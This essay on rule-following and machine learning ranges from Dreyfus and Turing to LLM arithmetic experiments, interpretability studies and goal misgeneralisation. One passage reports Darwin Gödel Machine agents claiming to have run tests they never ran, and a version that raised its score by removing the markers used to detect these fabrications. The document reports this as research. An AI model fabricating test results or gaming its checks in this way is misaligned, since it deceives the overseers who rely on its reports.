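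A programmer could add a rule for this use of "in", and more rules for understanding other departures from the rules. Dreyfus answered that speakers could break those as well and rely on the context to get their meaning across. He conceded that we may only feel we could go on doing this indefinitely, so his main argument starts instead from Wittgenstein's regress of rules:

- To apply a rule about words or actions, one has to recognise what kind of situation one is in.
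- If that took further rules, the regress would begin.
- People escape the regress because they already have a practical grasp of the situation. A computer can escape it only by responding to fixed signals that need no interpretation, such as holes in a card.
- Nobody has shown that the human world breaks down into such signals, and there are reasons to think it does not.

Recognising a chair, for instance, depends on the shape of our bodies, the custom of using furniture and the fact that people get tired. Dreyfus doubted that any set of separate facts could capture all this. He also considered a machine that misunderstands a new usage, is given the right answer and revises its rules, but objected that it would always lag behind people. This objection is weaker, because people also learn many usages by getting them wrong. A learner that has revised its responses to many odd sentences may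 also understand the next one without help.

Language models avoid the choice that Dreyfus offered. A model turns each piece of text into numbers that are the same wherever the piece occurs, so its inputs are fixed signals of the kind he described. Its later layers then mix in numbers from the surrounding text, so the word "pen" ends up with different numbers in a passage about pigs than in one about novelists. The model's response therefore depends on context even though its input signals do not, and no programmer had to divide the world into separate facts. Dreyfus could reply that a model trained on text has only descriptions of situations and is never in one. That may affect what the model understands, but it does not show that a machine with fixed rules must ignore context.

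### Traffic lights

Turing discussed an argument of this kind in 1950. A driver might have a rule to stop at a red light and go at a green one, but a fault could make both lights come on together. Stopping is probably safest, but it might cause another difficulty later. Turing agreed that nobody could provide rules of conduct for every situation, even just those involving traffic lights.

The lack of a definite set of rules for human conduct does not show that humans are not machines. Some people argue that a man who regulated his life by such a set would be no better than a machine, and that since no such set exists, men cannot be machines. This is invalid in the same way as arguing that whales live in the sea, a herring is not a whale, and so a herring does not live in the sea. Turing suspected that the argument also confuses rules of conduct with laws of behaviour. A rule of conduct is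 a precept that someone can be conscious of and act on, such as "Stop if you see red lights". A law of behaviour is a law of nature that applies to a person's body, such as "if you pinch him he will squeak". A person may have no complete rules of conduct and still be subject to complete laws of behaviour. Turing added that we know of no circumstances in which we could say we had searched enough and there were no such laws.

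A network that steers a car is in this position. It may have no precept for what to do when both lights are on, but its formula and weights will produce some response.

Dreyfus accepted that Turing had answered the argument about rules of conduct, but he found the phrase "laws of behaviour" ambiguous. He granted that human behaviour, considered as physical motion, is presumably lawful, and that a computer could in principle reproduce it by solving the equations for the nervous system. But he argued that this would not show that people think by processing information according to rules. A computer can also solve the equations for a ship's motion, and that does not make the ship a computer. This is a good reply to the theory of mind he was attacking, but his concession makes it hard to claim that no algorithm could produce human behaviour, because a computer that solves equations is following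 an algorithm.

He suggested that the calculation might be physically impossible, citing Hans Bremermann's estimate that no system can process more than 2 × 10^47 bits per second for each gram of its mass. On Bremermann's figures, a computer as heavy as the Earth, running for a billion years, would process fewer than 10^93 bits, too few to try every combination of 310 on-off switches. This seriously limits programs that search through all possibilities. But a simulation of a brain has to follow only one course of events, and the brain is subject to the same limit.

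### The engine block and the coconut

In *How Organisms Come to Know the World* (2022), Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman go further than Dreyfus and claim that organisms do some things no algorithm can. They rely on the psychologist James Gibson's idea of affordances, the things an agent's surroundings offer it, for good or ill. For example, a step offers a way up, and a locked door prevents entry. An engine block is meant for driving a car, but someone could also use it as a tractor chassis, a paperweight, a wine bottle holder or a hard edge for cracking coconuts.

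The argument has three premises:

- General intelligence requires the ability to find and exploit new uses of things.
- Nobody can list all the uses of a thing in advance, and one use does not follow logically from another. An engine block's being a good paperweight does not imply that its corners will open a coconut.
- An algorithm can only draw conclusions from, or recombine, what its formal description of the world already contains.

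Roli and colleagues conclude that "not all organismic behaviors are Turing-computable", and that artificial intelligence built from algorithms will never be truly general. They compare an algorithm's world to a box of Lego bricks, which can be built into an enormous number of things but only joined in ways fixed in advance. Someone who adds sticky tape and a cutter can no longer say in advance what the parts are.

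They think a body would not help. They imagine a robot that has to open a coconut and has only the engine block to do it with. By moving at random, the robot might hit the block and register that the block is hard and sharp. But it has no way to know that these properties matter and the block's position does not. If the task needs several such discoveries, the robot cannot tell that it is making progress until the coconut opens.

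Jaeger, Riedl and colleagues (2024), in *Naturalizing relevance realization*, argue that the difficulty arises before an agent can search for a solution, when it has to decide which features of its surroundings to consider. Algorithms work in a "small world", where someone has already defined the problem, whereas organisms live in a "large world", where the features that might matter are too varied to list and have no property in common. An algorithm searching for the relevant features would need a defined range of features to search, and finding that range would be another problem of the same kind. Jaeger and colleagues conclude that no formal procedure can completely capture how organisms find out what is relevant.

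They think organisms can learn in an open-ended way because organisms have goals of their own. A bacterium must constantly rebuild itself or die, so nutrients are good for it and toxins are bad. Nothing is good or bad for an algorithm, which has only the purposes that people give it.

### A fixed space and a list of categories

The third premise, that algorithms cannot go beyond their formal description, is weaker than it looks. In the Game of Life, which the mathematician John Conway devised in 1970, every cell on a grid is either on or off. A cell that is on stays on if two or three of its eight neighbours are on, and a cell that is off comes on if exactly three are. All other cells are off at the next step. One pattern of five cells reappears after four steps, shifted one cell diagonally. Enthusiasts call it a glider and have built working computers inside the game using streams of gliders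 as signals, though neither gliders nor signals appear in the rule.

Roli and colleagues could answer that every glider is one of the possible arrangements of the grid, so it was already in the predefined space. But being in a predefined space in that sense is hardly a restriction. Every English sentence is an arrangement of a few dozen characters, including the first sentence about opening a coconut with an engine block, yet the alphabet doesn't contain a list of uses for an engine block. Similarly, a program can have a fixed list of possible symbols or states without having a list of the categories that will turn out to describe them.

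The same distinction applies to the robot. Its program might represent shapes, weights and hardness without containing an entry for "nutcracker". If the robot tries out objects and records which actions open coconuts, it can find a use that its programmer never considered, even without prior information that hardness matters. Random trials would be very slow for a task with many steps. With 100 possible actions at each of five steps, there are ten billion sequences. But past experience can guide the search, as it presumably does for a crow.

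Roboticists have tried to build machines that work like this. *Building an Affordances Map With Interactive Perception* proposes that a robot should explore and form its own representations of what it can do with objects, because engineers cannot anticipate everything in an open environment. A review of robotic touch, *Developing Intelligent Robots that Grasp Affordance*, accepts that people can see uses for an object that they have never tried, but says they must compute these uses from what they remember. The review assumes this last claim, which Roli and colleagues deny, so it does not refute them.

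The regress that Jaeger and colleagues describe does not have to start either. Evolution gave frogs eyes that respond to small moving spots, so a frog does not have to search for the best features before it looks at a fly. Similarly, a machine can use a fixed procedure to select features without first having to select the procedure. Like a frog, it will sometimes select the wrong features.

A robot that was told to open coconuts and discovers how to do it with an engine block has found a new use for the block, wherever its goal came from. Perhaps only a being that can live or die really wants anything, but that is a separate question from whether a robot can discover new uses for things.

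### Are living things computable?

The argument also requires that organisms not find new uses by computable means. Suppose a computer could simulate a New Caledonian crow, a tree and a pile of sticks, down to the particles, to any desired accuracy. These crows are good at improvising tools, so the simulated one would eventually use a stick in a way that no crow had before. The program would contain descriptions of particles and forces, but no list of uses for sticks. An algorithm would then have done what the third premise rules out.

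One could resist this by denying that such a simulation is possible, even in principle. Jaeger and colleagues reject the physical version of the Church-Turing thesis, the claim that a Turing machine could compute any physical process. They argue that physical processes are not obviously made of discrete steps and are rarely deterministic in the way algorithms are. Turing had already replied to a similar objection about the nervous system. A differential analyser, a calculating machine that works with continuous quantities, might give slightly different values for π on different occasions. A digital computer could not predict which value would come next, but it could imitate the analyser by choosing among 3.12, 3.13, 3.14, 3.15 and 3.16 with suitable probabilities. Likewise, a simulation might fail to predict what a particular crow will do and still behave as a crow might.

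The parts of a living thing all produce and maintain one another, but this circular organisation does not show that living things are uncomputable. Roli and colleagues cite the biologist Robert Rosen, who represented this organisation in an abstract diagram and argued that no single model captures everything an organism can do. They acknowledge that other researchers have since modelled his diagram in a recursive program. They also compare their conclusion to Gödel's theorem, but this comparison has the same flaw as the arguments of Lucas and Penrose. Even if every formal model leaves something out, it does not follow that organisms escape all such limits.

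The alternative is to allow the simulation but deny that the simulated crow discovers anything. Jaeger and colleagues distinguish simulating a process from being that process, as Dreyfus did with the ship. If this is the objection, the argument is now about whether the reproduction is real agency, and it no longer shows that organisms do things algorithms cannot reproduce. Listing uses for an engine block cannot settle whether the agency is real, though that question may well be important.

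The argument therefore also needs the premise that living things are not computable, unless it is only about what counts as real discovery. Antikythera's *Survival*, a chapter of an online book about intelligence, starts from the opposite premise, that life is inherently computational. It argues that open-ended evolution requires a mechanism that John von Neumann described, which builds whatever its stored instructions specify, including copies of itself. The chapter says that such a mechanism is also a Turing machine. But even if every organism contains a computer, it might also do things other than compute.

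### Indeterminacy within computation

A third group of writers rejects the assumption that computation is closed and predictable. In *Contingent Computation* (2018), the philosopher M. Beatrice Fazi argues that Turing's discovery of problems that no algorithm can solve reveals an indeterminacy in computation itself, which does not come from noise, faults or human users. Luciana Parisi (not the Parisi who wrote *Complexity and intelligence*) makes a related argument about randomness in *Contagious Architecture* (2013). She draws on the mathematician Gregory Chaitin's number Ω, the probability that a program made of random digits will stop. No program can print all the digits of Ω, even though a definition a few lines long determines every one of them.

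Each digit of Ω has a definite value, and a trial-and-error procedure of Putnam's kind would eventually settle on it, so Ω is not indeterminate in the sense of Kripke's problem. The undecidability that Turing discovered also doesn't make any step of a program less fixed.

Fazi and Parisi contribute an interpretation of the theorem. Undecidability means that someone may know a program completely and still have no general method for working out what it will do. This is one reason to doubt that a rule already contains everything it will ever produce, which people tend to imagine in the way Wittgenstein's readers are tempted to imagine a machine's future movements. Undecidability doesn't explain learning, however, because a program can have undecidable behaviour without getting better at anything.

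Apprich (2025), in *Learning How to Learn*, looks to abduction for the missing element. Abduction is the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce's name for forming a hypothesis that would explain something puzzling. Deduction works out what follows from a hypothesis, and induction tests it, but Peirce held that only abduction introduces a new idea. Apprich thinks Bayesian belief networks, diagrams of possible causes and effects with a probability for each connection, capture at least a weak form of abduction.

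Suppose a doctor's network contains two illnesses, with a probability of 90% for a cold and 10% for flu. One in ten people with colds has a fever, and eight in ten people with flu do. If the patient has a fever, the probability of flu rises to 0.08/(0.08 + 0.09), or about 47%. The fever changes the probabilities of the illnesses already in the network. If the patient has malaria, which is not in the network, the network can't arrive at that diagnosis however many symptoms are added. Roli and colleagues make the same objection with the engine block. A program that only revises its probabilities for how well the block works as a paperweight will never discover that the block can also crack coconuts.

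Apprich distinguishes this weak abduction from a strong kind that would produce new concepts, and observes that people have so far used machine learning mainly to solve problems, not to find them. He quotes Luciana Parisi's suggestion that machines could form hypotheses about things no one has observed. A program can add entries to its own network, and it could even consider every hypothesis that a computer program can express. But it would then need a way to find the useful ones in a reasonable time, and Apprich does not provide one.

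### What counts as open-ended

Roli and colleagues call a process open-ended only if nobody could have defined its possibilities beforehand. They argue that simulated evolution fails this test. In Avida, a simulation from the 1990s, small programs copy themselves, compete and sometimes evolve into parasites. But they can exploit a new source of food only if the simulation's designers defined it as food. Roli and colleagues claim that all such simulations eventually stop becoming more complex. If so, this is a puzzle for the field, but the failure of some fairly small simulations does not show that every algorithm must fail.

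In 2024, Edward Hughes and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a definition that people can test without deciding what a program's rules implicitly contain. A system is open-ended for a given observer if its products are both novel and learnable. They are novel if later products keep getting harder to predict from what the observer knew at any given time. They are learnable if studying more of the earlier products makes later ones easier to predict. A clock is not open-ended because an observer soon knows everything it will do. Television static is not open-ended either, because watching more of it never makes it easier to predict.

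Under this definition, a system with fixed rules can be open-ended. Hughes and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo, a program for the board game Go, whose strategies surprised expert players and then taught them something. Go has fixed rules, and because it has a finite number of positions, it must eventually run out of novelty, though not within a human observer's lifetime. Someone who accepts Roli and colleagues' definition can reply that AlphaGo only explored a space its rules had defined. Because the two definitions have different criteria, evidence that a program is open-ended in one sense may not count in the other.

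### Programs that have found something new

In 2025, Jenny Zhang and colleagues described the Darwin Gödel Machine, a system that rewrites its own code. It begins with a single coding agent, a program that uses a language model to repair software. The system picks an agent from its archive, has it examine a record of its failures and propose a change to its own code, and then tests the new version. If the new version can still edit code, the system adds it to the archive, even if it does worse than its parent, because a poor version may lead to a better one later. After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of a set of real software problems, up from 20% at the start. On a second set, covering several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The changes included better tools for editing files and a step that produces several solutions and chooses among them.

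Turing's distinction between lasting and temporary rules fits this system. The agents' code changed, but the language model's weights, the tests and the procedure for choosing parents did not.

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in 2025, applies a similar method to mathematics and computing. A language model proposes changes to programs, and an automatic test scores the results. The system found a way to multiply two 4-by-4 tables of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than a method based on Volker Strassen's 1969 work uses. On more than 50 open problems in mathematics, it matched the best known result in about three quarters of cases and improved on it in about a fifth.

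In January 2026, Nat Sothanaphan published an account of a solution to problem 728 in an online collection of the mathematician Paul Erdős's problems, which concerns when one product of factorials divides another. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro and Aristotle, a system made by Harmonic, had found the proof, and a proof-checking program had verified it. Sothanaphan notes that the overall strategy resembles earlier work by Erdős and Carl Pomerance.

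These results count against the idea that algorithms can produce only what somebody foresaw, and against Dreyfus's prediction that machines would always trail people. They do not directly contradict Roli and colleagues, who can say that every proof is a string of symbols in a language people defined, and that the systems merely searched for it. But the same could be said of a human mathematician's proof in that language. If any result a program produces counts as implicit in its starting description, then no result could be evidence against the third premise, and we could not use the premise to predict what programs will be unable to do.

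The evidence has little bearing on the premises about goals and relevance. Erdős posed problem 728, and people decided that it was worth solving. AlphaEvolve needs someone to write the test that scores its attempts. The evidence also doesn't help settle whether living things are computable, or whether a program that finds a proof has the kind of stake in the result that Jaeger and colleagues consider essential.

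The Darwin Gödel Machine once found a use for code editing that nobody had listed, much as a person might find a new use for an engine block. Some agents had claimed to run tests that they never ran, so Zhang and colleagues asked the system to reduce such fabrications, which they detected with the help of markers in the agents' records. One version got a high score by removing the markers. The agents went on fabricating, and it was the researchers who noticed that the high score did not mean the problem was solved.

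## Which rules have trained networks learnt?

A high score can be a poor guide to what a system has learnt, as it was with the Darwin Gödel Machine. This is easier to detect in arithmetic, because people agree on the correct answer to a sum of any length. Researchers can therefore check whether a network still gives that answer when the numbers are longer than any in its training. They can also look inside the network for the steps that produce its answers.

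### Sums longer than any in training

Barman and colleagues trained language models with up to 7 billion weights to add numbers up to a certain length, then tested them on longer ones. They normally gave each model 50,000 training examples, and counted an answer as correct only if every digit was right.

| Model | Longest numbers in training | Correct within that length | 1–2 digits longer | 3–4 digits longer |
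|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 15 digits | 94.4% | 0.1% | 0% |
| Lucie-7B | 30 digits | 98.6% | 13.6% | 2.3% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 20 digits | 76.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3-0.6B with column labels | 20 digits | 91.8% | 72.9% | 34.2% |

The rule for adding stays the same as numbers get longer, so a network that had learnt it should do nearly as well with 16 digits as with 15. Llama-3.2-1B's accuracy instead fell from 94.4% with 15 digits to 0.1% with 16.

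In the last row, the researchers gave the network labels showing which column each digit belonged to. The labels contain nothing about carrying, yet with them the network got most of the slightly longer sums right, so the unlabelled network had probably failed partly because it lost track of which digits to add together. Barman and colleagues acknowledge that longer numbers test both how well a network represents long numerals and how well it adds them, and that their experiments do not fully separate the two.

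They also used a simple linear formula to try to read the last digit of the sum from the internal state of Llama-3.2-1B. After ordinary training, the formula gave the right digit 12.7% of the time, against 10% for guessing. After extra training that encouraged the network to represent digits explicitly, it was right 84.8% of the time. The network now had useful information about the answer, but it had not learnt a procedure that carried over to longer numbers. It still got only 0.1% of sums right when the numbers were three or four digits longer than in training.

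### Stating the rule outright

In another experiment, the researchers gave larger, ready-made models a rule for addition and asked them to write down the result of every step. The rule is to add the last digits of the two numbers and any carry, put the last digit of the sum at the front of the answer, remove the last digits of the two numbers and repeat. For 95 + 17, the first step is to add 5 and 7, write 2 and carry 1. The second is to add 9, 1 and the carried 1, write 1 and carry 1 again. No digits remain, so the last carry goes in front, giving 112.

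Qwen3-32B, an open model made by Alibaba, got 90% of sums right with five-digit numbers and 39% with 35-digit numbers. Llama-3.1-70B fell from 82% to zero. Qwen3-32B's written steps were much worse than its answers. This is how it added 55900 and 40560:

| Step | Correct carry | Correct answer so far | Model's carry | Model's answer so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 60 | 0 | 00 |
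| 3 | 1 | 460 | 0 | 000 |
| 4 | 0 | 6460 | 0 | 0000 |
| 5 | 0 | 96460 | 0 | 00000 |

The model added an unnecessary sixth step with a carry of 1, so its working leads to 100000. It still gave the correct answer, 96460.

Across all its sums, the model wrote the right carry in 49.4% of steps, about as often as if it had always written the same digit. Only 28 of its 594 correct answers matched the result of its own working. The paper's main text attributes 24 of the 90 correct five-digit sums to correct execution of the rule, but an appendix reports no correct executions, even with more lenient marking. On either count, the model rarely reached correct answers by applying the rule it had been given.

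Qwen3-32B's correct sums fit the rule in the prompt, but the model mostly did not use that rule to get them. In the *Blue Book*, Wittgenstein distinguished between fitting a rule and using it. The model must have used another method it had already learnt, since guessing would almost never produce a correct 35-digit sum. The prompt still affected its accuracy. At 35 digits, the model got 26% right when the researchers asked only for the sum, and 14% when they asked it to plan its own steps.

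Such gaps are even harder to detect with yes-or-no questions. Barman and colleagues gave the models 500 geometry problems together with the rule for solving each one, such as a test for whether three points lie on a line. The correct answer was "yes" for half the problems, so guessing would have scored 50%. OLMo-2-32B answered 57.4% of the problems correctly but gave a sound derivation for only 17.6%. Qwen3-8B, by contrast, gave a sound derivation for nearly every problem it got right.

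### Formulas and large numbers

The researchers also tested finding a rule separately from calculating with it, using 214 pairs of school word problems. In one pair, Janet gets 16 eggs a day, eats 3, uses 4 for baking and sells the rest for $2 each. The model has to turn this into a formula, (*a* − *b* − *c*)*d*. It then applies its own formula to the second problem, in which a laboratory makes 347 ceramic blanks, sets aside 53 and 89, and sells the rest for $17 each. The correct answer is $3,485.

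Qwen3-32B solved 91.6% of the second problems directly and 86.9% through its own formula. The smaller Qwen3-8B solved nearly as many directly (90.2%) but only 72.0% through its own formula, so it was considerably worse at stating a rule and using it. When the researchers raised the largest number in each problem to 13 digits, Qwen3-32B's score through its own formula fell to 43.5%.

Arithmetic errors caused most of that fall. Qwen3-32B found a correct formula for 191 of the 214 problems. It calculated the right answer for 181 of these with the original numbers, but only 90 with the large ones. If a calculator had evaluated the formulas, the model would have scored about 89% whatever the size of the numbers.

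Barman and colleagues' experiments tell us little about the strongest current systems. They tested ten open models on the word problems, the largest with 70 billion weights. They gave the models no calculator and switched off the Qwen models' "thinking" mode, in which those models write long working before answering. Theirs is a position paper, and they describe its experiments as intentionally narrow. They accept that tools could extend what a model can do. A model that can run code only has to recognise that it should add, then copy the digits correctly, and an ordinary program does the addition. An accountant with a calculator works in much the same way, and people do not usually say that she has stopped following the rules of arithmetic.

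### Adding by rotation

It is easier to find out how a network adds if the network is very small. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out, from a network's weights and internal numbers, how it computes its answers. In an early success, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) studied small networks trained on modular addition in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*. In modular addition, numbers wrap around as they do on a clock, so on a twelve-hour clock 8 + 6 = 2.

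These networks turn numbers into angles. Each hour on the clock is 30 degrees, so 8 becomes 240 degrees and 6 becomes 180. Together they make 420 degrees, which is a full turn plus 60 degrees, and 60 degrees is 2 on the clock. The network needs no separate step for wrapping around, because cosines repeat after every full turn. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) points out that 370 degrees has the same cosine as 10 degrees.

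The network represents each angle by its cosine and sine, and combines two angles *a* and *b* using formulas from school trigonometry:

cos(*a* + *b*) = cos *a* · cos *b* − sin *a* · sin *b*

sin(*a* + *b*) = sin *a* · cos *b* + cos *a* · sin *b*

For 8 and 6, the cosines are −0.5 and −1, and the sines are −0.87 and 0. The formulas give a cosine of 0.5 and a sine of 0.87, the values for 60 degrees. The network then scores each possible answer by the cosine of the difference between that answer's angle and 60 degrees. The answer 2 scores 1, its neighbours 1 and 3 score 0.87, and 8, on the opposite side of the clock, scores −1.

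Small inaccuracies could erase a lead of 0.13, so the network uses several circles on which the numbers go round at different speeds. If each hour counts as 150 degrees on a second circle, the answer 2 again scores 1, but 1 and 3 score −0.87. When the network adds the scores from both circles, the answer 2 gets a total of 2 and no other answer gets more than 1. According to *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), the networks that Nanda and colleagues examined used between three and eight speeds. Nanda and colleagues confirmed their account by analysing the weights and by removing components of the network's activity to see how its answers changed.

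Their networks first memorised the training examples and only much later began to get new sums right, a delayed improvement known as "grokking". Nanda and colleagues found that the rotation mechanism had been growing gradually before this seemingly sudden change, and that the network later removed the memorised answers. A network can therefore score perfectly on its training examples at two different times, using a different method each time. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) attributes the emergence of the circles to a "lottery ticket" mechanism, in which random starting weights happen to give some features a head start.

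Similar networks can reach the same answers by different methods. *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) calls the method above the Clock and reports that some networks use another, the Pizza. A Pizza network takes the midpoint between the two numbers' positions on the circle. The midpoint of 8 and 6 lies in the direction of 7, and twice 7 is 14, or 2 on the clock. If the numbers are almost opposite each other, the midpoint is close to the centre and its direction is hard to read, but the networks often run several imperfect copies of the method in parallel. Changing a network's width or the strength of its attention (the mechanism that combines information from different inputs) can switch it abruptly from one method to the other.

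*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* argues that both methods are versions of one more abstract algorithm, an approximate form of the Chinese remainder theorem. Under the exact theorem, the remainders after division by 3 and by 4 identify any number from 0 to 11. Dividing 8 by 3 and by 4 leaves remainders of 2 and 0, and dividing 6 leaves 0 and 2. The remainders add up to 2 in each case, so the sum of 8 and 6 modulo 12 is 2, the only number from 0 to 11 that leaves 2 both times. Whether two networks use the same method therefore depends partly on how detailed the description is.

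Anyone could find out which function the networks compute without any of this, because two numbers on a twelve-hour clock make only 144 possible sums, and all of them can be tested. But ordinary addition has infinitely many sums, so how a network adds can affect its answers to those nobody has tried.

### Rules of thumb in language models

*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024) concludes that language models add using a "bag of heuristics", a large collection of narrow rules of thumb. One neuron might raise the score of results in a certain range, and another might raise the score of results that fit a certain pattern of digits. No single neuron works out the sum, but their combined effect usually gives the right answer the highest score.

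Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) describes a more orderly version of this in Claude 3.5 Haiku, tracing how the model added 36 and 59. One path through the network estimated the size of the sum, while another computed its last digit, 5, from the 6 and the 9. Together they gave 95. When asked how it had got the answer, the model described the standard school method of carrying the 1.

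Schoolchildren also rely on a collection of narrow facts, the hundred sums of two single digits, but they learn to apply them in every column, however many there are. If a network instead has separate rules of thumb for each length or position, it will have none for a position that never came up in training. That would explain why the models that Barman and colleagues trained failed suddenly, although their experiments don't establish that this is the cause.

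### Several explanations of one network

Inspection can therefore eliminate some rules that are consistent with a network's answers. Suppose one researcher thinks a network reuses the same mechanism in every column and another thinks it has separate mechanisms for fifteen columns. They will expect the same answer to every sum in its training. If they look inside and find fifteen mechanisms, they can predict, before anyone tests it, that the network will fail at sixteen digits. Inspection seems to offer part of what Kripke's sceptic asked for, a fact about the machine that favours one continuation over another.

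Answering this question depends on whether researchers can tell which mechanism a network has. A common test is to copy part of the network's internal state from one run into another. Suppose a network sees two pairs of pictures and has to say whether both pairs show the same relation, either sameness or difference. The researchers suspect that it first judges each pair and then compares the judgements. They run it on two pairs of matching pictures, and it answers "yes". They then run it with a second pair that doesn't match, and copy the part of its state that supposedly records this into the first run. If they are right, the answer should change to "no".

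Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, asked whether only one explanation can pass tests of this kind. They trained a tiny network to compute XOR, which gives 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. One way to compute XOR is to check that at least one input is 1 but not both. Another is to check whether only the first is 1 or only the second is. The network had two hidden layers of three neurons, so the researchers could search it exhaustively. They found 85 parts of the network that gave perfect answers by themselves, and each part could be interpreted as a set of logical steps in about 536 ways on average. They also tested two complete algorithms by transplanting states, and both passed perfectly.

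When the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number, but only up to about four tasks. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that large language models might behave differently, though they think anyone who expects the problem of multiple explanations to disappear at that scale should show why. They also suggest that the problem may not matter if we only want an explanation to help us predict and control the network.

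The network computes XOR under all their explanations, which differ only in the method they attribute to it. The sceptic can use the result only where different methods would give different answers to new cases, as with the fifteen columns.

To test whether a network has learnt a particular algorithm, researchers need a map between the network's internal numbers and the algorithm's steps. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that if there is no limit on how complicated the map can be, any algorithm can be made to fit any network that solves the task. The proof assumes that the network is large enough for the algorithm, that no layer loses information about the input, and that every layer can still produce every output.

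They then tried complicated maps on networks that had learnt nothing. One task was to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the right answer is Juana. An algorithm for this task fitted language models with random weights perfectly. The fit must have come from the map, not from anything the models had learnt. A map did badly when they tested it on names it had not been trained on.

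In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) reply that implementing an algorithm is indeed easy in this sense, but that not every such algorithm explains what the network does. A good explanation should predict the network's behaviour in cases that researchers did not use to find it. For example, researchers who know how a network checks whether a price lies between two others should be able to predict what it does when the prices are in Turkish lira. A map that works only for the names it was trained on does not meet this standard. Geiger and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which this kind of analysis helped to predict how models handled variants of a task.

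Researchers can also restrict themselves to simple maps, such as those that only rotate or stretch the network's internal numbers. In the experiment with names, such maps came close to a perfect fit only once the network had been fully trained. But *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows that simple maps can mislead too. Suppose a model has a neuron that is −1 for "man" and +1 for "woman" but has no effect on anything. Another neuron is −1 for singular and +1 for plural, and determines whether the model writes "is" or "are". A researcher tracks the sum of the two neurons, which is −2 for "the man" and 0 for "the woman". She transplants the 0 into the run for "the man", leaving the idle neuron at −1. The other neuron has to become +1 to make the sum 0, so the model writes "the man are". This wrongly suggests that the model uses gender to choose the verb.

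Sutter and colleagues found features of this kind in real models, both in grammar and in two-digit addition. They conclude that passing the transplant test is necessary but not sufficient for a faithful explanation. This problem is less serious for the rotation account of modular addition, because Nanda and colleagues also analysed the weights directly and tested the effect of removing components. For large language models, where that is much harder, a claim about which rule the network uses is more convincing if it has predicted answers that surprised people.

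### Telling a slip from a different rule

Even a correct account of a network's mechanism doesn't settle what counts as a mistake. Geiger and colleagues imagine a network that matches an algorithm in every case but one. We could say that it uses the algorithm and makes an error in that case, or that it perfectly carries out a different algorithm with the exception built in. Kripke raised the same difficulty about malfunctioning machines.

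People also make slips in long sums. Someone who gets 99.9% of columns right will get only about 37% of thousand-digit sums right, but nobody would conclude that she means something else by "plus". Likewise, a score that falls as sums get longer does not by itself show that a model has failed to learn addition, and the way it falls is more informative.

If slips happen at a steady rate, a 35-digit sum offers seven times as many chances for one as a five-digit sum. Qwen3-32B got 90% of the five-digit sums right, so at that rate it would get about 48% (0.9⁷) of the 35-digit sums right. It scored 39%, so slips could explain most of the decline. The same calculation gives 25% for Llama-3.1-70B, but that model got none right. Llama-3.2-1B should have lost only a few points when the numbers became slightly longer than those in its training, but its accuracy fell almost to zero. This looks much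 more like a limit to what it had learnt than an accumulation of slips.

The wrong answers are also evidence. If a model gives 28 for 19 + 19, 36 for 27 + 19 and 41 for 38 + 13, it is dropping the carry each time, and we can predict that it will give 64 for 46 + 28. Slips don't usually allow such predictions. Repetition of the same wrong answer is weaker evidence, because Barman and colleagues set their models to choose the most probable output at every step. Even an isolated error would recur whenever they asked the same question.

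Better conditions should also remove slips without the rule being taught again. A person who loses her place in a long sum does better on squared paper. The column labels similarly helped Qwen3-0.6B, but the researchers had to train the network with them, so it may have learnt a different method. Written working helps people, but it lowered Qwen3-32B's score on 35-digit sums when the network planned its own steps. This makes it harder to attribute its errors to a lack of space for working.

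Geiger and colleagues suggest two reasons for saying that a network made an error in following an algorithm, rather than perfectly following a different algorithm that includes an exception. The larger system may treat the odd answer as an error and tend to correct it, or the algorithm without the exception may be simpler and predict new answers better. A tendency to correct errors would be a fact about the system, but a network with frozen weights and nothing to check its answers has no such tendency. The second reason helps researchers choose a description, but it does not answer Kripke's sceptic. Finding that the network reused a single mechanism in every column would not answer him either, because he could still ask about numbers too long for the network to read, as he can with an ordinary adding machine.

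## What do learning systems do where their instructions give no answer?

Two people who disagree about a long sum can settle it by a method both accept. They may have no such method for deciding what "be helpful" requires in an unusual case, or what someone who gave a few demonstrations wanted. Developers nevertheless train systems with demonstrations, rewards and written principles, and the systems then respond to cases that none of these covered.

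### A coin at the end of the level

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) describes an early example. The researchers trained a neural network to play CoinRun, a simple video game in which the player starts at the left of each level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to a coin. They rewarded the network only for reaching the coin. The levels varied a great deal, but the coin always lay at the right-hand end, next to a wall. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the network still dodged obstacles competently, but it generally ignored the coin and went on to the end of the level. They call this goal misgeneralisation, in which a system keeps its skills in new circumstances but appears to use them for an unintended aim.

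The training record fits both "get the coin" and "go to the right-hand end", because in every training level a player who did one also did the other. If the researchers had wanted the network to reach the end and had rewarded it for that, it would have received the same rewards at the same moments, and training would have changed its weights in the same way. Only the researchers' intentions distinguished the two aims, so the network's inductive bias determined which one it acquired. Langosco and colleagues suggest that networks tend to pick up whichever aim is easier to learn. Moving right is useful throughout a level, whereas the coin matters only at the end.

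A few informative examples make a large difference. When the researchers placed the coin at random in 2% of the training levels, the network became much better at pursuing it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) describes a repeat of the experiment in which scattering the coins over the last fifth of each level was enough for the network to find them anywhere.

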